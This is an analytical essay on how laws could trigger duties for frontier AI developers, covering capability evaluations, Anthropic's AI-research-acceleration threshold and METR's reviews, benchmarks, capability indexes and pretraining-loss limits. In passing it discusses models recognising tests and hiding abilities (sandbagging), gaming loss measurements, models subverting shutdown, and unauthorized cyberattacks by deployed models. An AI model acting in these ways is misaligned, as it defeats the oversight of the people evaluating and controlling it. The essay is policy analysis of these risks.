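Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have published frameworks that specify in advance which capabilities would create an intolerable risk without safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some frameworks list the safeguards a model then needs, while others require a second assessment of the risk that remains after the developer adds safeguards. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models similarly define tiers of risk, largely in terms of what a model can do, and commit to proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. They can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act.

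Under both arrangements the developer makes most of the decisions, and the American state laws can then penalize a large developer for breaking its own framework. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how much discretion this leaves. In a simulated influence campaign, a "helpful-only" variant of the model scored within the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test no longer seemed hard enough to separate strong models and its targets were simulated people. Both objections are fair, but the testers knew the targets were simulated before they saw the score. If a law let developers raise such objections after seeing the score, few results would trigger a duty.

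Companies can also change the thresholds. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a voluntary framework, and new versions took effect on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026. The version adopted in February had already shifted emphasis from yes-or-no capability thresholds toward overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of an earlier system card. This shift is a sensible response to uncertain tests, but it gives courts less to enforce.

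### Effort, independence and timing

A capability evaluation measures what testers managed to get a model to do, which may be less than it can do. Testers try to draw out the model's best performance, which they call elicitation, by for example trying different prompts, giving it tools and allowing many attempts. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to check whether a low score reflects inability or only a refusal to answer, and whether the training data contained the test. For the second step of the procedure, two competent testers will get the same result only if a written protocol fixes the model version, the tools, the budget and the number of attempts.

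Even skilled outside evaluators can run out of tasks hard enough to find a model's limits. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. When METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access.

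If a high score brings new duties, the developer has a reason to want a low one. Even an honest tester can produce a low score by no longer trying once the model has failed enough times. In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about how people used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the company's report.

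Evaluations also come late. An unfinished model may do badly on a test that it would pass after fine-tuning, and by the time the model is finished, the developer may already be using it internally. METR recorded its observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before it published them. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. A duty that begins only when testers publish their results, or when the model goes on sale, does not address risks from earlier internal use.

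### What a negative result proves

If a model fails at a dangerous task in all 100 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The calculation is the same as for years without a catastrophe. The last column below shows why this matters when an attacker can keep trying.

| Attempts in the test, all failures | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
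|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3.0% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |

These limits apply only to attempts like the ones in the test. Levy and Perl likewise note that, in their own proposal for certifying AI systems, the reliability of a statistical check depends on which inputs the tester samples. Suppose a model succeeds 1 percent of the time with the testers' prompts and 20 percent of the time with tools an attacker builds later. It would have a 37 percent chance of failing all 100 attempts in the test, and the testers would then report a limit of 3 percent.

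Models can also recognize some tests and behave differently in them than they would in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that its models may have stronger hidden abilities. A negative result is then much less informative. Suppose officials think there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous. Harmless models always pass the test, and a dangerous model that did its best would pass only 5 percent of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to

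(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90) ≈ 0.6 percent.

Now suppose a dangerous model has an even chance of recognizing the test and hiding its ability. It would pass 52.5 percent of the time. By the same calculation, a model that passes would then have a 5.5 percent chance of being dangerous, about ten times as high as before. Repeating the test would not help if the model recognized it every time.

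A positive result doesn't have this problem, because completing a realistic attack demonstrates the capability. It may still be a false alarm if the task was easier than a real attack or its solution was in the model's training data.

### Verdicts by weight of duty

Applied to capability evaluations used alone, the proposed pass marks give a different pattern from the one for compute.

| | Notify | Publish and test | Licence or halt |
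|---|---|---|---|
| Risk and duty | Passes | Passes, because each test concerns a named danger | Fails until legislators state an acceptable level of risk |
| Measurement | Passes, with a written protocol | Passes only if outsiders can test the model under the same conditions | Fails near the cut-off |
| Association | Passes | Plausible if the task closely resembles the danger, but largely unmeasured | A success in a realistic simulation may pass, but a failure does not show safety |
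| Developers' responses | Passes, because the main ways to avoid a high score are known | Fails if the developer runs the test, since weak testing is cheap | Unproven, unless outsiders confirm that the ability is gone |
| Alternatives | Doubtful, because compute is cheaper and available earlier | Passes, because the test is more direct than compute | Depends on whether safeguards would be enough |
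| Errors at the cut-off | Doubtful, because nobody can count the developers covered before testing | Fails for small human studies, but possible for automated tests with many attempts | Fails |

Evaluations are therefore a poor way to identify developers but a better way to decide what those developers must do. Legislators could require a cheap automated test from a wide group of developers, including those below the compute threshold, and a longer study only for models that score high. A positive result could justify mandatory safeguards, but a negative result should exempt the developer from few obligations. Regulators should repeat any test whose result is close to the cut-off.

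### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Most company thresholds concern what one model can do. Anthropic also has one for how fast AI is speeding up its research, since rapid progress could produce dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet this threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is that the company observes or expects its models to improve at twice the baseline rate. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and even greater acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

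On 2 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in paperwork for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company judged that this model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, Anthropic told investors it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. But the company did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

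METR had meanwhile studied the same question with unusual access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of about two and a half people on the work full-time for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. METR measured progress partly with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

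| METR's estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same data, other analytical choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment, using evidence beyond the index | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the overall rate has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level. That satisfies Anthropic's wording, which requires only that AI account for a substantial part of the acceleration, but it would not satisfy a statute that required AI alone to double the rate.

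In an earlier case, the decision depended on what had caused the acceleration. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, the company's index showed progress speeding up by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where analysts placed the change in trend. *Overview*, a summary of the model's system card, reports that Anthropic attributed the speedup to human researchers and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

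The public also received a simpler account than METR did. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

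Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions and report where redactions mattered, but it could not describe some material, including forecasts for future models. Sam McCandlish, who oversees the policy at Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the review or see the unredacted text, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra published this view in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), four days before Anthropic announced its determination.

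### Whether a statute could rest on that judgment

The argument for basing a trigger on expectations is that measurements come too late to give much warning. By the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research that produced it is over. Anthropic has admitted to investors that in the past it did not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. Legislators who require observed results would therefore lose much of the advance warning.

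Such a judgment could support a duty to notify a regulator when a developer observes or expects a doubling. The developer would have to attach its data and a forecast with numbers and dates. A year later, the regulator could compare the forecast with what happened and give the developer's next forecast more or less weight accordingly. Requiring numbers and dates would also fix a weakness of Anthropic's announcement, which is so general that no later event could clearly prove it wrong.

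The judgment could not yet support a halt, because the intervals in METR's analysis extend well to either side of the cut-off and analysts have to estimate both the earlier rate and AI's share of the change. A heavier duty would probably change the answers too, since a company that had to stop its research after meeting the threshold would have a strong reason to expect 1.9 instead of 2. At present, meeting it commits Anthropic mainly to its own plans for closer monitoring, security research, alignment tests and further reports. The company treats more demanding measures as recommendations for the whole industry and writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

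Secrecy is easier to solve. A regulator with a duty of confidentiality could read what Anthropic withheld from the public, as METR's staff did. Mowshowitz (2026) suggests in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the US Congress subpoena the full report. The workload also looks manageable. METR's review took about 27 staff-weeks, so yearly reviews of eight developers would need roughly five full-time people, if the companies cooperated as fully and the regulator could hire people with the right skills.

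### Capabilities written into a bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would define superintelligence in federal law by what a system can do. It has not passed. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions: a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, and a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill would also pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had set safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved, which the sponsors call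 the "corporate death penalty".

The bill would also ban systems with listed "precursor" traits, which Congress would treat as warning signs of superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that it would prohibit programs that can subvert shutdown commands. *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026) objects that the bill covers systems already in use. The objection has some force, because the sponsors' summary also counts the ability to conduct unauthorized cyberattacks as dangerous, and the Hugging Face incident showed that at least one company's models had that ability.

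Covering current systems is part of the sponsors' purpose. Sanders argues that society should not let AI companies make their technology more advanced, because they admit that they do not fully understand it and that it is escaping their control. The summary also treats dangerous abilities more leniently than superintelligence. The new department would supervise the removal of an ability such as subverting shutdown, whereas it would supervise the destruction of a superintelligent system. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

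This answers the complaint that the bill is over-inclusive, but it doesn't solve the problem of measurement. The summary does not specify how many attempts a model gets, what tools it may use or how often it must succeed to count as having a prohibited ability. The phrase "easily be modified" makes the result depend even more on the tester's skill. As with any negative result, a developer also cannot prove that an ability is absent. Removing a model's ability to attack networks may also remove much of its ability to defend them.

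Congress could name the traits and let the department define the tests, as the EPA defined tests for the toxicity of wastewater. Developers would then have a protocol they could follow and challenge. Until those tests exist, the traits could support a duty to report and investigate, but not prison terms, because nobody could determine whether someone had crossed the legal threshold.

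## Testing benchmark scores, capability indexes and training loss as triggers

A government could also base a trigger on a model's general capability. Training compute is only an indirect estimate of this. Researchers measure general capability with single benchmarks, indexes that combine many benchmarks, and pretraining loss. These describe the model itself, so they could identify an efficiently trained model that used less than 10^26 FLOP. But like compute, they don't point to a particular danger, so at the first step of the procedure they suit the AI Act better than California's law.

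### How single benchmarks wear out

MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, was once the standard way to compare language models. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent when the test appeared in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93 percent. Companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

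Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score close to its maximum. A saturated benchmark can still show that a model exceeds a cut-off of, say, 60 percent, but nearly every new model will exceed it, and legislators cannot raise the cut-off above the maximum score. Saturation can happen faster than a legislature can amend a statute. The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, in March 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9 percent on it.

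Leaked questions also distort scores. Models learn from huge amounts of web text, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers. Suppose a model can really solve 60 percent of the questions but has memorized the answers to a randomly distributed 30 percent of them. It will score

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 72 percent.

A developer that wants to advertise its model has little reason to look for such leaks. If a high score triggered legal duties, the developer would have good reason to find them, but also a reason to make the model score below its ability.

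Even a fresh benchmark may not measure what its name suggests. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) is a systematic review in which 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurring problems in how researchers defined the ability being tested, chose tasks and scored answers, and these problems undermined the conclusions. In the terms of hiring law, these are failures of construct validity. ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, is meant to test general reasoning, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model with only 76 million parameters scored 35.69 percent on the benchmark's public leaderboard. That score could mislead a regulator, because a model that small is very unlikely to help anyone attack a power grid.

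### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 also shows why a statute that uses a benchmark has to specify the test setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two setups. In the standard one, a model can carry forward notes it chooses to keep as it plays. The other, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The table combines ARC Prize's September results for GPT-6 Astra with the later scores that Faisal reports.

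| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

A law with a 75 percent cut-off would cover only Claude Fable 5.2 if it used the standard setup, but all four models if it used the adapter.

A limit on testing costs would not solve the problem, because the adapter run that scored 99.9 percent cost about $19,000, while the standard run that scored 62.7 percent cost about $26,000. Raising the reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased GPT-6 Astra's standard score from 38.6 to 62.7 percent, but with the adapter it scored at least 98.4 percent at every level from medium up. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch. A legal test would therefore need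 to specify the software around the model, the effort level and the version of the benchmark.

ARC Prize reasonably uses the standard setup to compare companies' models under the same conditions. A regulator concerned about danger should normally use whichever setup produces the higher score, since an attacker would do the same.

OpenAI's incentives would change if a legal duty depended on its benchmark score. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official setup had understated what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. The opening summary of its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gave the 99.9 percent score without the standard one. If scores above 75 percent triggered an audit, the company would have an equally strong reason to prefer the standard setup.

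### How an index puts models on one scale

A capability index combines many tests, so it depends less on any one of them. Different models are run on different tests, however, so a simple average would reward a developer for choosing easy ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this with item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who took different exams.

The method gives every model an ability, C, and every benchmark a difficulty, D, on the same scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, sets out the equation that Epoch AI uses:

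expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope, α, determines how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability.

Here is an invented example with two benchmarks. Both have a slope of 1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0.

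| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| B | Not tested | 73% | 4 |
| C | 27% | Not tested | −1 |

Model A scores 88 percent on the easy benchmark, which has a difficulty of 0. Since σ(2) = 0.88, A's ability is 2. A scores 27 percent on the hard benchmark. Since σ(−1) = 0.27, A's ability is one unit below that benchmark's difficulty, which is therefore 3. Model B scores 73 percent on the hard benchmark, so its ability is one unit above that difficulty, at 4. Model C's ability is one unit below the easy benchmark's difficulty, at −1. B and C are therefore five units apart, although they were never tested on the same benchmark. The equation predicts that C would score about 2 percent on the hard benchmark.

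Real scores never fit this neatly, so Epoch AI's software searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. The ability scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, and the ECI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (Epoch AI, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, 2026). If those two models had abilities of 2 and 4 in the example, one unit of ability would equal 10 ECI points.

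### What an index leaves uncertain

Epoch AI publishes an uncertainty range with each score. In the data behind its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.99, with a range of 151.54 to 158.38. If a law set a cut-off of 155, nobody could be confident whether the model was above it. The range extends further above the score than below it, probably because few benchmarks were hard enough to show how much better the model might be. An index is therefore still partly limited by the saturation of the benchmarks it combines.

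A capability index also covers only the subjects its benchmarks test. Epoch AI compared progress on the ECI, two other measures and an index built from WeirdML, a programming benchmark that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. Progress on the first three accelerated when companies began training models to reason, but progress on WeirdML did not. Epoch AI notes that the first three mostly test mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers and reinforcement learning works well. The contrast is weak evidence because the WeirdML data covered only about a year before reasoning models. Still, an index made mostly of mathematics and code could rank a model low even if it was unusually good at planning a biological attack.

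*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial summary, notes that the method can estimate a model's ability from any subset of benchmarks. A developer trying to stay below a cut-off could therefore submit results only from tests that its model does badly on, so a regulator would have to choose the tests.

Outsiders also need access to the tests. Anthropic uses its own version of the ECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal, according to *Epoch AI*, another unofficial summary. Scores from Anthropic's version are not directly comparable with the public ones. The public index therefore does much better than the private version at the second step of the procedure.

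### Lewis's objection to the units

Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units. A rise from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius is the same increase in temperature as a rise from 30 to 40, but nobody knows whether a rise from 130 to 140 on the ECI is the same gain in capability as a rise from 140 to 150. The equation assumes the two gains are equal. Researchers could replace σ with a differently shaped curve that fitted the scores about as well, and the gaps between models would change.

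His second reason is that the index might keep rising steadily even if AI progress slowed. People design new benchmarks to distinguish between the latest models, and each new benchmark might detect smaller differences than the last. The equation can separate AI progress from this change in benchmarks only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape. Without this assumption, the data show little more than how the models rank.

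A trigger with a single cut-off only needs a scale that puts models in the right order. Suppose the best models of four successive years score 130, 140, 150 and 160. If the upper end of the scale were stretched, the same models might score 130, 140, 155 and 180. A cut-off at the third model's score, 150 on the first scale and 155 on the second, would cover the same two models. Lewis accepts that the order is roughly preserved, and he finds a correlation of about 0.97 between ECI scores and plain rankings.

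But on the first scale progress was steady at 10 points a year, and on the second it accelerated from 10 points to 15 and then 25. A trigger based on the speed of progress therefore does need a scale with equal units. For example, Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends partly on whether models are improving at twice the baseline rate, and METR's estimate of 1.9 times relied on Anthropic's index. A different but equally defensible scale could have put that estimate well above or below two. A law that increased a duty for every 10 points above the cut-off would have the same problem.

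A cut-off also needs a scale that stays the same from year to year. Lewis notes that Epoch AI first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and now gives it 150 because Epoch changed the scale. A drafter could avoid this by naming a reference model instead of a number, so that the duty applied to any model that scored above GPT-5 on a specified version of the index.

### Time horizons, and tests that are too short

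METR's time horizon measures ability in human working time, a unit that legislators would find easier to understand. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it has a 50% success rate. METR estimates this by fitting a curve to the model's success rates, which usually fall as tasks get longer.

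The estimate of the task length at which a model succeeds half the time becomes unreliable once the model can do most of the longest tasks in the set. Suppose the longest tasks are 20 that take people 16 hours each. A model completes 18 of 20 four-hour tasks and most of the 16-hour ones. The analyst fits a logistic curve to both success rates and extends it until it falls to 50 percent, which happens beyond 16 hours, where there are no tasks to test the estimate.

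| 16-hour tasks completed | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 64 hours |
| 16 of 20 | 171 hours |
| 17 of 20 | About 2,900 hours |

Two extra successes multiply the estimate by 45. METR reached this sort of ceiling when it tested Claude Mythos 5 in June. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, points out that companies justify releasing models partly by citing upper limits on the risk. Those arguments lose much of their support when the tests no longer provide such limits. The post suggests measuring models on unsolved problems instead, but nobody knows how long a person would need to solve one.

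A trigger based on time horizon only needs to establish whether a model is above the cut-off. A test with 16-hour tasks can show that a model exceeds an eight-hour cut-off, even if it can't show by how much, but the same tasks would not work for a cut-off of a month. Like other general measures, the time horizon also reflects skill at the tasks in the set, which may differ from skill at something dangerous.

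### What pretraining loss measures

Loss avoids the ceiling because no model predicts text perfectly. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and notes what probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token in a text that the model has not seen, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

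loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

If a model gave three tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, its loss would be (0.22 + 0.69 + 2.30) / 3 = 1.07. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity, because perplexity is e to the power of the loss.

Low loss does not guarantee correct predictions. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that perplexity, which is calculated from loss, does not always favour the more accurate model. Suppose one model ranks the right token first 80 percent of the time, giving it a probability of 0.6 in those cases. A second model ranks it first only 70 percent of the time but gives it a probability of 0.9. When they are wrong, both models give the right token a probability of 0.2. Their average losses are 0.73 and 0.56, so the less accurate model has the lower loss.

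### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed using loss to help pace AI development. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that AI's intelligence comes mainly from training models to predict, or equivalently compress, very large amounts of data. Measuring that process could therefore reveal progress that tests of specific skills miss.

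*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to the current method of monitoring a model by reading the reasoning it writes out. This would be an industry standard, not a law, but it would work like the heaviest kind of trigger, because a developer that reached the limit would have to stop.

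OpenAI also published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on text from its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. OpenAI's models would take 11 months to pass through Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 at the earlier rate but seven weeks at the later one, so small errors in choosing a limit may soon make little practical difference. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Cotra supports tracking perplexity and calls it a natural metric for many pacing schemes. He also notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test text and that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement.

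The proposal fails the first step if loss is the only indicator, because Pachocki does not name the danger that the limit would prevent. He would presumably answer that a general measure is needed because the dangers are unknown. That could justify extra monitoring as loss approaches the window, but it does not explain why development should stop at 0.70 rather than 0.75 or 0.65.

### Kaplan's reply

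Twelve days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in the post that disclosed the company's compute figures. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

First, training loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal index. The figures below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post.

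| Model | Approximate pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but their index scores differ by 15.5 points. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, but its score is 12 points lower.

If developers had agreed to stop at a loss of 0.89, they could have built o3, the strongest of the four, but not GPT-4.5. No limit could have blocked o3 while allowing the less capable GPT-4.5, because GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3's 0.902.

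The comparison also shows why pretraining loss fails Prentice's criteria, which require a surrogate to capture a treatment's whole effect. Reinforcement learning, the treatment here, raises the index score without changing pretraining loss. The index is only a proxy for danger, but if loss cannot account for differences in general ability, it is unlikely to account for differences in the harm that ability makes possible.

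Kaplan chose examples that support his argument, and the index scores come from a private scale. But Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses, but their index scores rise from 130 to 133 to 140. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens may have affected that comparison.

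Over longer periods, training loss does track progress. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) thinks loss has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks became obsolete. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge that later training lets it use. If he is right, a limit on loss might eventually restrict what reinforcement learning can achieve, but the four OpenAI models show that reinforcement learning can achieve a lot before then.

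### Gaming and tokenisers

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make a model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. For example, it could train the model to assign 10 percent of its probability to a meaningless token in every prediction. This would shrink all the other probabilities to nine-tenths of their former size, adding −ln(0.9) = 0.105 to the loss, nearly four times the difference in loss between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The developer could then easily discard the meaningless token whenever it used the model.

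Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss would be harder for developers to game than most other plausible measures, but agrees that deliberately worsening a model's loss on a known text would be trivial. A regulator could make this harder by testing on secret text and inspecting the training code. Detecting subtler choices, such as teaching a skill after pretraining instead of during it, would require judging the developer's reasons.

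Comparing training loss across companies raises another problem, even when developers are honest. Each company has its own tokeniser, the software that divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, so the negative logarithms total 1,125 for both.

| | Tokens in the passage | Loss per token | Loss per character (5,500 characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 1,250 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
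| Second company | 1,750 | 0.64 | 0.20 |

A loss limit of 0.68 per token would force the second company to stop, although its model is no better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic would hit a naive limit first. OpenAI employees replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for this difference was not hard. Measuring loss per character solves the token problem, but the companies would still have to test on the same text. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company currently measures loss on its own data, so outsiders can compare only the shapes of the curves.

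### The pull towards reinforcement learning

The third objection is that developers who could not lower pretraining loss any further would probably put more resources into reinforcement learning. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), Kaplan considers this route more dangerous because it may be more likely to make models behave in ways people don't intend. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which models learn through rewards, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

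If Kaplan is right, a loss limit could increase risk while the loss stayed at a value that looked safe. His evidence is incomplete, since flawed environments might be a fixable engineering problem and nobody has directly compared the risks of the two stages. Still, under the fourth step, whoever proposes a halt must show that holding loss steady would hold the risk steady, and Pachocki has not done so. Anthropic also warned, as Lorica reports, that companies could use a pause in pretraining to find better training methods. Progress might then jump once the limit was lifted.

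Alongside training loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki had already allowed for "other measurements", so the two mainly disagree about how much weight to give training loss.

### What the companies stand to gain

OpenAI and Anthropic both have interests in the outcome. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's training losses gives competitors a clearer picture of its position, so the disclosure put the company at a disadvantage. But OpenAI would benefit if its preferred measure became the standard, particularly a per-token measure that made Anthropic look closer to the limit.

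Anthropic would benefit from a standard that gave more weight to its own overall capability index. It built the index, chose most of the benchmarks and keeps many of them private. It also had a commercial reason to resist limits on pretraining, since Kaplan's post showed that its own training loss was falling too. Still, publishing its loss curve was a notable concession, because the company had redacted much of METR's key evidence only a month earlier.

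Either man's argument could still be right, and the figures for GPT-4.5 and o3 matter just as much whoever compiled them. But a regulator should not let either company supply both the measure and the test, and it could check Kaplan's rankings against Epoch AI's public index.

### Verdicts on the three measures

The pass marks proposed earlier give these results for each measure used alone.

| | Notify | Publish and test | Licence or halt |
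|---|---|---|---|
| Single benchmark | Doubtful, because the score comes only after training and the test soon saturates | Passes only if the tasks closely resemble a named danger | Fails |
| Capability index | Passes, if the regulator chooses the tests and fixes the version | Plausible for deciding which models need closer testing, except near the cut-off | Fails, because general ability is not evidence of a specific danger |
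| Pretraining loss | Passes for models from one company, if an outsider supplies the text | Doubtful, because it misses gains from reinforcement learning | Fails, because it can stop the weaker model and push developers towards a riskier method |

A capability index is a better legal trigger than a benchmark score or training loss. It could cover the efficiently trained models that a compute threshold misses, if developers below that threshold also had to put their models through a cheap set of tests.

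Loss would be more useful as a figure developers report than as a cut-off. A regulator could require each large developer to measure every new base model's loss on the same secret text, and to run the same benchmarks before and after reinforcement learning. If loss stayed level while scores rose sharply, the regulator would know that later training was producing the gains and could direct its inspectors to that stage.

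## Setting the cut-off when both kinds of error are costly

Once legislators have chosen an indicator, they must set a cut-off, and raising or lowering it usually reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Third Way, a think tank, argues that the most pressing question is how to capture the most worrying capabilities without hampering development, rather than which definition of a frontier model is technically correct. Decision theory offers a simple rule for making that trade-off and shows which quantities legislators have to estimate.

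### When a duty is worth imposing

Take one model that may or may not be dangerous, and one duty, such as an audit. If the model is harmless, the duty costs B. If the model is dangerous, the duty prevents a net loss of D, meaning the harm it avoids minus what the duty itself costs. Each choice can go wrong in one way:

| | Model is harmless | Model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Impose the duty | Lose B | No error |
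| Do not impose it | No error | Lose D |

If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, imposing the duty loses (1 − p) × B on average, and leaving it out loses p × D. The duty is therefore worth imposing when p × D is greater than (1 − p) × B, which rearranges to

p > B / (B + D).

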